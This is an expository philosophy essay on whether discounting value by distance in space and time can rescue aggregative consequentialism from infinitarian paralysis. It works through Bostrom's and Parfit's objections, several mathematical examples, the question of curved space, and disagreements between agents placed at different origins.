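# Discounting value by distance in space and time as an answer to infinitarian paralysis

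## How would discounting by distance rescue ethics in an infinite universe?

Spatiotemporal discounting gives a benefit or harm less weight the farther it is, in space and time, from a chosen point, usually the here and now of the person deciding what to do. Economists routinely use a form of discounting by time when they weigh costs against benefits. Moral philosophers discuss discounting by both space and time, mainly as a possible answer to one problem. If the universe is infinite, theories that judge acts by how much good they add to the world seem to imply that no act adds any good.

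Infinitarian paralysis is a problem for forms of aggregative consequentialism, the view that right acts are those that make the world best, where a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, is the familiar example. Philosophers call the parts that bear value "locations", which may be people, experiences or regions of spacetime, depending on the theory.

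### Why adding up value fails

In a finite world, each harm changes the total value, however large the total is. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) imagines that a hundred thousand other planets had holocausts of their own. The human one would then be a tiny share of the world's suffering, but it would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total, so preventing it would have made the world better by that much.

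Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive value ε, it has infinitely many locations worth ε or more and infinitely many worth −ε or less. Fixing ε excludes worlds whose local values shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. For example, the series 1 − 1 + ½ − ½ + ¼ − ¼ + … adds up to zero in any order. In a canonically infinite world, the good and the bad each add up to infinity. In standard cardinal arithmetic, adding a finite number to an infinite one gives the same infinite number, so saving a life does not increase the total good, and a murder does not increase the total bad.

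The net total is even more of a problem, because it is undefined. Suppose infinitely many locations are worth +k and infinitely many are worth −k. If they are grouped as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …, every bracket equals k and the sum grows to plus infinity. If they are grouped as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …, every bracket equals −k and the sum falls to minus infinity. Both groupings use infinitely many terms of each sign, and ordinary addition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

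Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis, since all acts are equally good if none can change an infinite or undefined total. Causing a holocaust would be no worse than preventing one, which he takes to be as clear a refutation as a moral theory could suffer. Even vast improvements make no difference to the total. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, compare a world where infinitely many locations each have value 1 with one where the same locations each have value 2. Nearly everyone would call the second world better, but plain summing ranks them equally because both totals are infinite.

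*Population ethics in an infinite universe* starts from the observation that, on widely accepted cosmological theories, spacetime and its population are probably both infinite. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, discuss how the worry about paralysis arises from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely rapidly. If it is true, infinitely many good events and infinitely many bad ones will happen with probability 1, whatever anyone does. Doubting the cosmology doesn't help much, because if an agent gives even a small probability to a canonically infinite world, the expected total value is still infinite or undefined for every available act.

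### Where discounting enters the theory

Bostrom takes an aggregative theory apart into four components, so that one can ask which of them to change:

- The value rule specifies which things have value, and how much.
- The domain rule specifies what goes into the sum. By default this is everything in the cosmos, counted uniformly.
- The aggregation rule specifies how to combine the local values. By default one adds them.
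- The selection rule specifies which acts are right, given the result. By default these are the acts that maximise the expected value of the world.

Changing the value rule looks hopeless, because an infinite universe of the kind cosmologists describe contains infinitely many instances of anything someone might value, such as pleasure, virtue or democratic government. Any repair has to change one of the other three rules.

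Discounting changes the domain rule by multiplying each local value by a weight before adding it to the sum. A discount function gives the weight for each distance from a point called the origin. The default domain rule is the special case where every weight equals 1. A toothache in another galaxy is still just as bad for the creature that has it, the sum is still an ordinary sum, and the right act is still the one with the highest expected total.

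Bostrom lists four criteria for a successful repair. It must end the paralysis. It must avoid what he calls fanaticism, where a minute chance of an infinite good overrides every finite consideration. It must preserve the spirit of aggregative consequentialism, since giving up too many of the intuitions behind the theory in effect abandons it. And it must not distort moral reasoning in subtler ways, as ignoring all infinite possibilities would. He leaves open how wide a range of cases a theory must get right, from only the situations people are likely to meet to every conceivable case, however far-fetched. Undiscounted summing fails even in the situations people are likely to meet, because in every actual decision there is some probability that the world is canonically infinite.

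### The arithmetic

The simplest case is a row of locations at distances 0, 1, 2 and so on from the agent, each with value 1. Without weights the total is infinite. Now let the weight at distance n be 0.9 to the power n. The total becomes

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10.$$

Suppose the agent can add one unit of value at distance 5. The weight there is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The total therefore rises from 10 to about 10.59, and the act makes the world better. The same unit would add 1 at the origin and about 0.005 at distance 50. Doubling the value everywhere, as in Tarsney and Wilkinson's comparison, raises the total from 10 to 20.

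The weights also fix the problem of the undefined sum. If the locations alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1 at the origin, the weighted good comes to about 5.26 and the weighted bad to about 4.74, for a net value of about 0.53. Since both sums are finite, regrouping the terms can't change the net value. The weighted values form a well-behaved series, like 1 − 1 + ½ − ½ + …, even though the values themselves never shrink.

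Real space is more demanding than a row, because there is more of it farther out. A thin spherical shell of radius r and thickness dr has volume 4πr² dr, and one can sum the value in all of space by adding up such shells, as Ord (2025) does in *Evaluating the Infinite*. Suppose value is spread evenly with density d, and let the weight be exp(−r/L), where L is the distance over which the weight drops to about 37%. Then the total is

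$$\int_0^\infty d\, e^{-r/L}\, 4\pi r^2\, dr = 8\pi d L^3.$$

The volume of the shells grows as r², but the exponential eventually shrinks much faster, so the weighted total is finite for any finite L, even one of billions of light years. About 92% of that total comes from beyond L, and the shells that contribute most lie at a distance of 2L.

Gentler discounting can fail. If the weight falls off as 1/r² at large distances, it cancels the growth of the shells, so each shell of a given thickness contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. If it falls off as 1/r³, the contributions shrink as 1/r, and the running total still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. A power-law weight therefore has to fall faster than 1/r³. For example, the weight (1 + r/L)⁻⁴ gives a finite total of 4πdL³/3.

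Discounting only by distance in time doesn't solve the problem of infinite space, as Tarsney and Wilkinson point out. If infinitely many people are alive at this moment, the value at this moment is already infinite or undefined, and multiplying it by a positive weight, however small, doesn't change that. Discounting only by distance in space also fails. Each year would contribute a finite amount, but if the years go on forever and the contributions stay the same size, their sum is infinite. An endless supply of such years is plausible, because on at least some versions of the dominant cosmological model, the universe lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations can still produce life.

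Discounting by distance in both space and time gives a finite total in this simple setting. If d is now value per unit of volume per unit of time, and the weight is exp(−r/L) multiplied by exp(−t/T), where T is the equivalent of L for time, the discounted value of the whole future is 8πdL³T. (An infinite past would need a discount as well.) All of these results assume that the density of value stays bounded. If it grows fast enough with distance, the discounted total can still be infinite.

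### Discounting the benefit itself

People discount the future for many reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with this proposal. The clearest way to keep them apart is a formula that Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economics literature:

$$V = \int \Delta(t) \sum_i w(i,t)\, dt.$$

Here w(i,t) is the well-being of person i at time t, and Δ(t) is the weight given to well-being at that time. Economists also use a discount factor for consumption, which is the amount of consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit at a later date. That factor can fall over time even if Δ(t) stays at 1 forever, for instance because later people are richer. For discounting to answer infinitarian paralysis, Δ itself must fall with distance in space as well as time.

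Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, illustrates a falling Δ with a discount rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a harm to each of 99 people today counts the same as an equal harm to each of 100 people next year, and counts for more than that harm to each of 2 million people a thousand years from now. The suffering of the 2 million has less weight even though, in this example, they are no less certain to suffer and no better off.

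Discounting for distance is different from allowing for uncertainty. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considers radiation that might escape in 400 years. Somebody may have found a countermeasure by then, which would make deaths less likely, but any deaths that did occur would matter just as much. Russell adds that standard decision theory already accounts for such doubts in the probabilities, so also lowering the outcome's value counts them twice.

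If later generations are richer, that is a reason to discount goods sent to them, because an extra sandwich does less for someone who has several than for someone who has none. This discount reflects only the smaller benefit, and it no longer applies if later generations turn out poorer. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, notes that one can allow for wealth directly, without a separate discount rate for time.

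People have reason to prefer getting resources early because they can invest them. Parfit gives the example of a policy that risks causing genetic deformities, combined with a plan to compensate the victims. Compensating a victim twenty years from now requires setting aside less money today than compensating one now, because the money will grow. But the lower cost of compensation doesn't make the deformity any less bad, and the argument doesn't apply if nobody is actually going to pay.

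None of these reasons would make an infinite total finite. People in distant galaxies aren't systematically richer than people here, and their happiness isn't a delayed return on an investment. Uncertainty comes closest, because a civilisation that faces a constant risk of ending each year has a finite expected duration. But Ord shows that uncertainty about how low the risk is can easily make the expected duration infinite again. And a chance that the future will be cut short doesn't reduce the infinite number of people who already exist across space.

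### Bostrom's verdict

In a short subsection (3.1), Bostrom grants that discounting could keep infinities out in certain cases, though it would have to cover both time and space. His first objection is that the drawbacks are "forbidding". Many philosophers are suspicious of temporal discounting when it is proposed as a basic truth about value rather than a convenient shortcut. He reports that spatial discounting has struck people as plainly absurd, citing Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard.

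He also complains that the method would do little to end the paralysis, because for any discount factor there are possible worlds where value grows with distance faster than the weights shrink. In both complaints, he measures distance from the decision-maker without questioning that choice.

A footnote considers another kind of discounting, in which a location contributes less the more value there is elsewhere, much as an extra dollar does less for a millionaire. This would guarantee a finite total but leave the paralysis in place, because one more unit of good would add nothing in a world that already contains infinite good and bad. The total must also change when an agent does a finite amount of good, as it does under discounting by distance in the worked cases above.

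When Bostrom later considers combining remedies, he first drops the ones he finds least promising, including discounting. The only modified domain rule he keeps is the causal approach, which counts only the consequences of the agent's own acts.

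## Does discounting make the value of every world finite?

Discounting gives a finite total when value is spread evenly, but value could be arranged in other ways. Let the weights at successive locations be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the values there be 2, 4, 8 and so on. The discounted total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

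The discounted total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite, even though the weights add up to only 1 and every location has a finite value. If every value doubles, the total becomes 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is also infinite. The theory therefore ranks the two worlds equally, although every location is better off in the second. Adding one unit of good also leaves the total unchanged. If some values are positive and others negative, the total can again be undefined. For example, values of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

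Bostrom's second objection rests on worlds of this kind. He describes the growing values as centred on the decision-maker. If the weights are exponential, the total is also infinite for agents elsewhere in such a world, so the case is less contrived than it sounds. Moving the agent a distance a from the centre divides each weight by at most exp(a/L), and dividing an infinite total by a fixed number leaves it infinite.

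### Why only a cut-off is safe

Steeper discounting doesn't guarantee a finite total. Suppose infinitely many locations have positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, shrinking as fast as one likes. Let the location with weight wₙ have the value 1/wₙ, and let every other location have the value 0. Each of these values is finite, because no wₙ is zero. But each weighted value is wₙ × 1/wₙ = 1, so the sum over infinitely many locations is infinite.

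So a set of weights guarantees a finite total for every assignment of finite values only if finitely many of the weights are positive. This condition is also sufficient, because a sum of finitely many finite numbers is finite. If there are locations at arbitrarily large distances and the weights never rise with distance, the weights must be zero beyond some finite distance R.

Bostrom calls the region beyond R an "ethics-free zone" and says that it would make a travesty of aggregative consequentialism. He describes the discount rate as becoming infinite at R, which is true even if the weight falls smoothly to zero. For the weight 1 − r/R, the proportional loss per extra unit of distance is 1/(R − r), which grows without limit as r approaches R. A famine just past R still counts for nothing, even though the weight does not drop suddenly there.

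Bostrom adds that even this drastic step fails if a single location can have infinite value. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* treats such cases as a separate problem from cases with infinitely many locations. In his example, only three people exist, and one of them, Happy Hannah, has infinite utility. Giving chocolate to Sad Susie would raise her utility from 1 to 2, but the total is infinite either way. Discounting Hannah's utility for distance doesn't make the total finite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. A cut-off would help only if Hannah lived beyond it.

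The proof fixes the weights first and then chooses a world whose weighted total is not finite. If a numbered list of worlds with finite local values is fixed first, some positive weights make every total finite, even if the list is infinite. For example, the weight at location n can be 1/2ⁿ divided by one plus the largest absolute value found there in any of the first n worlds. But an agent who chose weights this way would let a list of hypotheses determine how much a stranger's pain matters, and might have to revise the weights on hearing of a new hypothesis.

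Enright (2025), in *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate*, defends discounting against the charge of travesty. He replies that a consequentialist in an infinite world with no ethics-free zone would be an agent with "truly infinite moral concern". He takes no view on whether such an agent could exist, or whether anyone needs to develop a decision theory for one. His more modest aim is to make it possible to compare worlds that may contain infinities.

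This reply is too quick as it stands. An agent who uses the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has no ethics-free zone, yet the weights add up to 1, so in one sense the agent's concern is finite. The weighted total becomes infinite only in worlds where the values grow fast enough to offset the shrinking weights. Enright is partly right, because the proof shows that no agent can give every location positive weight and also guarantee a finite total whatever the values are. But an agent could give up either of these, and failing to rank some strange worlds seems a smaller loss than ignoring a famine because of where it happens.

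### A ceiling on local value

The obvious reply to Bostrom is that there is a limit to how much value a real location can hold. Suppose that no local value is above M or below −M, and that the weights add up to a finite number W. The absolute weighted values then add up to at most MW, so the total converges to the same number whatever order the values are added in, and it lies between −MW and MW. An extra unit of good at a location still raises the total by that location's weight. Economists often build such a limit into their models. Enright defines the functions they use to evaluate infinite streams of well-being as taking only bounded values as inputs.

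A discounted total can be finite even if the values have no upper limit. For example, values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a discounted total of 2. With exponential weights, the total is finite if values grow as any fixed power of distance. It may not be finite if values grow about as fast as the weights shrink.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith considers the appeal to a ceiling as a defence of simplicity weighting, which weights a location by how short a description picks it out. Under this weighting too, a world's value can be infinite if the values at its locations grow fast enough. A defender might say that the relevant locations are momentary experiences, and that a moment can hold only so much pleasure even if a life can be of any finite length. Carlsmith objects that this "feels like denying the hypothetical, rather than handling it." He notes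 that the rest of the philosophical literature discusses worlds with values 1, 2, 3 and so on all the time, and he doubts that anyone can be so confident about how much fits into an experience.

His complaint applies equally to discounting by distance, but the discounter could respond by limiting how much well-being counts instead of how much there can be. For example, a location with well-being v could count as v/(1 + |v|), which always lies between −1 and 1. Well-being of 2, 4, 8 and so on then counts as 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, and the discounted total is about 0.76. Doubling everyone's well-being raises the total to about 0.86, so the better world now ranks higher.

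The drawback of this formula is that it has strange implications for extreme suffering. Someone who falls from −10 to −20 loses about 0.04, while someone who falls from 0 to −1 loses 0.5. Any other formula with a lower limit has a similar consequence, since making terrible suffering even worse must eventually count for almost nothing. A classical utilitarian would find that hard to accept, even if they had no objection to discounting by distance.

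A limit on the value per person also isn't enough if people become more crowded with distance. If the population doubles at each step while the weight halves, every step contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. The limit has to apply to the value in a region of a given size, and the number of such regions at each distance mustn't grow too fast.

### Hyperbolic space

The number of regions at each distance depends on the geometry of space. Hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, has more room far away than flat space does. *It's All Ok* (Chen and Zaldarriaga 2025) uses a formula for distances in a negatively curved universe which implies that a sphere of radius r has area 4πR² sinh²(r/R). Here R is the radius of curvature, which is larger the closer space is to flat. At large distances this area grows in proportion to exp(2r/R).

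If value has an even density d and the weight is exp(−r/L), the total is

$$\int_0^\infty d\,e^{-r/L}\,4\pi R^2 \sinh^2(r/R)\,dr = \frac{8\pi d L^3}{1 - 4L^2/R^2}, \qquad L < R/2.$$

When R is very large compared with L, this total is almost the same as the flat-space result, 8πdL³. At L = R/4 it is a third larger. It grows without limit as L approaches R/2, and is infinite for any L of R/2 or more. Power-law weights give an infinite total whatever the power. These totals can be infinite even if nobody in this world has an extraordinary life, and value is spread evenly, with no special centre.

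Space might be negatively curved. Chen and Zaldarriaga discuss a hint of this in galaxy surveys and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The estimated R is about 21 Hubble lengths (a Hubble length is roughly 14 billion light years), with flat space about two standard deviations away. At that R, L would have to be under about 150 billion light years.

*Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) uses supernovae and galaxy surveys without the microwave background. Its main estimates favour negative curvature with a radius of only about two Hubble lengths, again with flat space about two standard deviations away. Without the nearer supernovae, this preference weakens, and one of the three samples slightly favours positive curvature. The microwave background analysis in *SPT-3G D1* (2026) is consistent with flat space at one standard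 deviation, or at 1.9 when it includes galaxy-survey data.

None of this is conclusive, and more data may not settle the question. *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012) notes that any claim about the curvature of the whole universe goes beyond the finite part we can see. It also explains that in one kind of eternal inflation, where bubbles form within a space that keeps inflating, each bubble contains a negatively curved universe. So an agent has a reason from physics to take hyperbolic space seriously.

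Hyperbolic space rules out some popular discount functions, but a discounter can still get a finite total in two ways. One is to choose a smaller L, which means caring even less about distant people. The other is to use a weight such as exp(−(r/L)²), which eventually shrinks faster than any exponential and so gives a finite total for every R.

### Infinite expectations

A finite total in every possible world still isn't enough, because agents have to choose without knowing which world they are in. Suppose an agent gives world k a probability of 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every location in world k has value 2ᵏ. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the discounted total of world k is 2ᵏ, which is finite. But the expected total is

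$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^k}\cdot 2^k = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

A cut-off can't fix this, because the expected value at the origin alone is infinite. The agent could give zero weight to everywhere else and still be paralysed. Meacham counts having infinitely many possible outcomes as a separate source of trouble, and no way of discounting by distance deals with it.

In this example, each world has its own limit on how good a moment can be, but no single limit applies to all of them. An agent who believes there is a limit but doesn't know what it is may face the same problem. Whether the expectation is infinite depends on how fast the agent's credence falls as the possible limit rises. If world k had a probability of 3/4ᵏ instead, the expected total would be 3. Limiting how much well-being counts, as with v/(1 + |v|), would also make the expectation finite, provided the sum of the weights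 has a common limit across worlds.

### Does a small credence matter?

Whether these cases refute discounting seems to depend on how strict a standard a moral theory must meet. On the strictest standard Bostrom describes, a theory should be rejected if it gives a sufficiently implausible verdict in even one possible case, including one that is physically impossible. Discounting fails that standard unless it adopts a cut-off or limits how much well-being counts.

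Under a more lenient standard, a theory must give sensible advice in somewhat realistic cases, including every case we have a non-trivial chance of facing. People who hold this standard may accept a few bad verdicts in exchange for a simpler or more complete theory. Under the most lenient standard, a theory must only normally avoid perverse advice in the cases we are most likely to face. Discounting appears to meet this standard easily, since nothing we observe suggests that value grows exponentially with distance from Earth.

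That appearance is misleading if the right act is the one that maximises expected value. As with undiscounted totals, even a one-in-a-trillion credence that the discounted total of good is infinite brings the paralysis back. Bostrom makes the same argument against counting only the consequences of one's own acts. Current physics suggests that those consequences reach only finitely many locations, but a reasonable agent gives some probability to current physics being wrong. He concludes that this approach fails even in our own situation, and so fails even the least demanding standard.

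In the comments on *On infinite ethics*, David Manheim, co-author of a paper arguing that the value relevant to decisions is finite, rejects this argument. He says that a non-zero chance that physics is wrong is not enough reason to take such cases seriously, and that most past changes in physics have tightened the limits on what is possible. Carlsmith holds that the remaining chance still matters, and that ethical theory generally aims to cover physically impossible cases anyway.

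Manheim gives a good reason for a very low credence, but in an expected-value calculation that has the same effect as a high one. The agent can avoid paralysis only with a credence of exactly zero or a different decision rule. Bostrom considers a rule of ignoring infinite possibilities, which he calls "infinity shades", but he finds it ad hoc and likely to distort other decisions. For example, a research council that followed it would refuse to fund any project premised on an infinite universe, however strong the evidence became.

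### Diminishing returns for the whole world

Bostrom's footnote 29 gives a formula for the other kind of discounting, by how much value there is elsewhere. Let U⁺ be the amount of positive utility in the world and U⁻ the amount of negative utility, and let the value of the world be

$$V = e^{-U^-} - e^{-U^+}.$$

V always lies between −1 and 1, however fast utility grows with distance, so its expected value is finite. In a world with no negative utility, the first unit of positive utility raises V from 0 to about 0.63, while the eleventh adds only about 0.00003. If U⁺ is infinite and U⁻ is finite, reducing suffering still improves the world. For example, cutting U⁻ from 2 to 1 raises V from about 0.14 to about 0.37.

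In a canonically infinite world, however, U⁺ and U⁻ are both infinite, so both exponentials are zero and V is 0, the same value as a world with nobody in it. V stays at 0 even if everyone's happiness doubles.

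## Is it wrong to count distant people for less, and distant from where?

Even when discounting gives a finite total, it does so by counting some people's suffering for less because of where and when they live. Bostrom's objection to this rests on a passage from Parfit. An earlier version of the passage, in Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, contains the following argument:

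1. Distance in time roughly correlates with facts that matter morally, such as how likely an effect is and how well off the people it reaches will be.
2. Distance in space roughly correlates with such facts too. Our families often live in the same building as us, and most of our fellow citizens live closer than most foreigners.
3. Nobody thinks these correlations justify caring less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard.
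4. Distance in time is no better a reason for caring less than distance in space.
5. So a discount rate for time is unjustified as well.

Parfit supports the comparison by showing that the usual reasons for discounting later events do not apply to all of them. Suppose a new airport would destroy some beautiful countryside that people would have enjoyed every year. Enjoyment cannot be reinvested, so returns on investment are no reason to count the later years for less. Others defend discounting because without it we could be required to make unlimited sacrifices for the future. But a discount rate can favour preventing a minor catastrophe soon over a major one later, even when both would require the same sacrifice from us.

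Cowen and Parfit (1992) give the example of someone who learns, just after turning twenty-one, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert one evening. At a discount rate of 1% a year, their losing sixty years of life would have counted for about as much as someone in Cleopatra's day losing three seconds, so the dessert could easily have been worth it.

Parfit argues that because it is absurd to discount for distance in space, it is also absurd to discount for distance in time. Bostrom's objection does not depend on that analogy. Anyone who discounts to get a finite total has to discount for both, so the absurdity of a discount per yard is enough to defeat the proposal. Showing that time differs from space would therefore defend only the economists' discount rate, which applies to time alone.

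The weak point is the claim that nobody accepts a discount per yard. It describes what people think when they consider dams and airports, where ordinary sums work well. Someone who believes the alternative is paralysis has a reason to reconsider the discount. The claim is also slightly exaggerated, since Frances Kamm, for one, has argued at length that distance in space can affect our duties to help.

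Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of optimal saving, seems to have taken both sides on discounting. In 1928 he called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point to a passage published in 1931, after his death, in which he compares his picture of the world to a drawing in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He adds, "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time." He reasons that the eventual cooling of the universe is so far off that its present value, at compound discount, is almost nothing.

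Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the 1928 remark just repeated the economic orthodoxy of the time. The two remarks may also be compatible. A perspective drawing shows how things look from one place and doesn't imply that the stars are small. It would have been consistent for Ramsey to care less about distant things while denying that this was a sound basis for public policy.

### Duties to people who are near in time

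In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, someone in a bunker can deactivate only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would stop the first.

Lloyd also re-examines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that critics of discounting often cite. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd explains the difference by arguing that two deaths can be equally bad even if our duties to prevent them differ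 in strength. Frederick himself warned that respondents may have doubted whether the later lives would really be saved.

Lloyd suggests that nearness in time matters because sharing responsibility for the same events is a special tie, a little like friendship. He starts from the region of spacetime that a person can still influence. Someone living five days from now will be able to influence almost everything the person in the bunker can influence now, while someone living in seventy years will have missed the first seventy years of it. Beard and Kaczmarek object that living people could have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations that later generations could not share. They find it absurd that contemporaries should owe each other more merely because they could have done wrong together.

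Lloyd's account gives him an answer to the analogy with space. Suppose two people live at the same future date, one near and one far away, and both are within the agent's reach. Everything either of them will be able to influence lies within the region the agent can influence now, and their two regions are the same size. Each region therefore overlaps with the agent's by the same amount, so the duty to save them doesn't weaken with distance in space. This is a reasonable reply to Parfit, but it doesn't help someone who needs a discount for space.

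Lloyd's discount for time would not make an infinite sum finite either, because it levels off above zero. He rejects an exponential discount because it eventually ranks saving one person today above saving a billion people in the future. At 1% a year, this happens after about 2,100 years if the duty is proportional to the number of lives. Lloyd finds that ranking extremely implausible at any distance. He holds that in addition to the special duty, we have a general duty to save anyone, which does not weaken with time.

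If the weights level off at, say, 0.1, and infinitely many future people each have a well-being of 1, the weighted total is still infinite. This is no objection to Lloyd, who is comparing the strength of duties, not adding up the value of worlds. But the leveling off, which makes his view believable, also means that the view can't prevent paralysis.

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, bases a discount on kinship instead. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about more remote descendants. Kinship gives nobody a reason to favour an unrelated stranger who is born sooner. Mogensen replies that this limitation largely disappears for decisions the whole world makes together, such as those about climate change, because the next generation consists of the present generation's children, and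 later generations are more and more distantly related to the present one.

Parfit considered discounting for kinship and thought it should level off too, since it's hard to see why the fifth generation should concern us more than the sixth. He also denied that such discounting applies to severe harms. Mogensen answers Parfit's objections, but kinship discounting faces a different one in an infinite universe. Beings in remote galaxies aren't our descendants, so kinship can't rank them by distance. If they all have the same positive weight, the total is infinite or undefined, and if they all have zero weight, most of the universe counts for nothing.

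Beard and Kaczmarek argue that only people alive now can help people alive now, whereas future people can also get help from their contemporaries. They compare this to two collapsed mineshafts joined by a tunnel that rescuers can use in only one direction. A rescuer in the first shaft should give priority to the miners there, because nobody can come from the second shaft to help them. But they say this reason disappears if rescuers can move both ways, as people can in space.

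These arguments give some support to favouring people near in time, but none supports a weight that shrinks towards zero with distance in space.

### Where distance starts

Anyone who discounts by distance also has to say where they measure it from. Bostrom doesn't raise this as an objection to discounting, but it may be more serious than the two he does raise, because it arises even when every total is finite.

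Suppose the values at a row of locations are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and the weights halve with each step from the origin. If the value at the origin is v, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{v+k}{2^{|k|}} = v\left(1 + 2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right)\right) = 3v.$$

The k terms cancel, because each step up on one side matches an equal step down on the other. An agent at the location worth 5 gets a total of 15 and would prefer this world to an empty one. An agent at the location worth −5 gets −15 and would prefer the empty one. They disagree even though they agree about everyone's well-being and use the same discount function. Discounting more gently makes the disagreement larger. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, the total is 19v instead of 3v.

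Bostrom raises a very similar objection to a method he likes better. The method uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite number makes it bigger. To find a world's value, one adds up the value inside a region centred on the agent, expands the region step by step, and treats the sequence of running totals as a single hyperreal number. If every location is worth 1, for example, the running totals 1, 2, 3, … define an infinite number, ω.

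His world w₁₇ has two infinite segments:

$$1, 1, 1, 1, \dots, \dots, -2, -1, 0, 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

The agent is somewhere among the ones, infinitely far from everything in the second segment, so there is no natural place in that segment to start expanding from. Starting at the location worth −1 gives running totals of −1, −3, −5, …, and so a value of −2ω + 1. Starting at the location worth 1 gives 1, 3, 5, …, and so a value of 2ω − 1. Bostrom concludes that the segment's value is undefined and counts this as a gap in the method.

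The second segment is the same row of values as in the discounting example, and both methods multiply the starting value by a positive number. Bostrom finds a gap in w₁₇ only because the agent isn't in the second segment. If two agents were in that segment, his method would give each a definite answer, and the answers could have opposite signs. A discounter whose weights shrink towards zero can put a value on w₁₇ only by giving the whole second segment a weight of zero.

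### Two agents, two rankings

Now suppose that a life at distance r has weight exp(−r/L), with L = 50 km, and that two towns are 100 km apart. From either town, a life in the other weighs exp(−2), or about 0.135. An agent in the first town can save one person there or seven people in the second. The seven distant lives count for about 0.95, so the agent saves the one. If the same agent travels to the second town before deciding, the seven lives count for 7 and the one left behind for 0.135. The ranking flips after only about 1.4 km of the journey.

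No discount function can avoid this kind of disagreement. Let w(0) be the weight of a life in one's own town and w(100) the weight of a life 100 km away. If two towns are 100 km apart, an agent in the first weights them in the ratio w(0) to w(100), and an agent in the second in the ratio w(100) to w(0). The ratios are equal only if w(0) = w(100), which means not discounting over that distance. Discounting over time at a constant rate causes less trouble for a single agent, because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as both get closer, and because nobody can travel back and forth between dates as they can between towns.

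A defender could reply that 50 km is a silly choice for L. An L of ten billion light years would also give a finite total in the simple cases, and the weights of the two towns would then differ by only about one part in 10²¹. With a T of ten billion years, a death two thousand years from now would lose only about two ten-millionths of its weight, so discounting would not excuse Cleopatra. This reply handles the everyday examples well, but beings in galaxies twenty billion light years apart would still disagree as the two towns do, and nothing seems to determine what L should be.

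The defender can also say that value is agent-relative, so that each agent should rank worlds from their own position. A parent can favour their own child without claiming that the child matters more than other children, and other parents may favour theirs. Similarly, "weigh people by their distance from you" is one rule for everybody, and it privileges no place. This answers the charge that the origin is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why distance from the agent should matter in the way that the relationship between parent and child arguably does.

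Agent-relative rankings also lead to bad results when several agents follow them. Suppose an agent in each town can save either one person at home or seven people in the other town. Each maximises value by their own ranking by saving the one at home, so two people survive. If each had saved the seven instead, fourteen would have survived. Both agents consider that outcome much better, valuing it at about 7.95, compared with 1.14 for what actually happens.

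Whether this still counts as consequentialism is partly a question of terminology. Each agent does what leads to the best world according to that agent's ranking, and some philosophers call such theories consequentialist. But Bostrom set out to rescue the view that there is one ranking of worlds, which everyone has reason to promote. He also notes that classical utilitarians wanted everybody to count for one, and that treating people's location as morally relevant would depart from the intuitions behind their theory. An agent-relative discount departs further from those intuitions than most repairs do.

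### Moving observers

A discounter who chooses the agent's here and now as the origin still has to account for the agent's motion. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about how much time separates two events. Two people who pass each other at walking pace disagree by four or five years about which events a billion light years away are happening now.

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson uses such disagreements mainly against expansionism, which compares worlds by the value inside growing regions. He notes that the disagreements also affect pure time discounting. In one of his cases, a civilisation on the planet Erid will last forever, and an agent can either leave the planet alone or set it moving. The inhabitants' lives are equally good either way.

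Suppose the planet Erid could either stay at rest or move at 4/5 of the speed of light, and would produce one unit of value per year by its own clocks either way. For an agent who stays at rest, each year on the moving Erid would last 1/√(1 − 0.64), or about 1.67 years. If the weight halves every year by the agent's clock, the discounted total is 1 if Erid stays still and about 0.46 if it moves. For an agent travelling along with the moving planet, the total is about 0.46 if Erid stays still and 1 if it moves. Discounting for distance in space as well would widen the gap, since each agent sees Erid recede in the case that already has the lower total.

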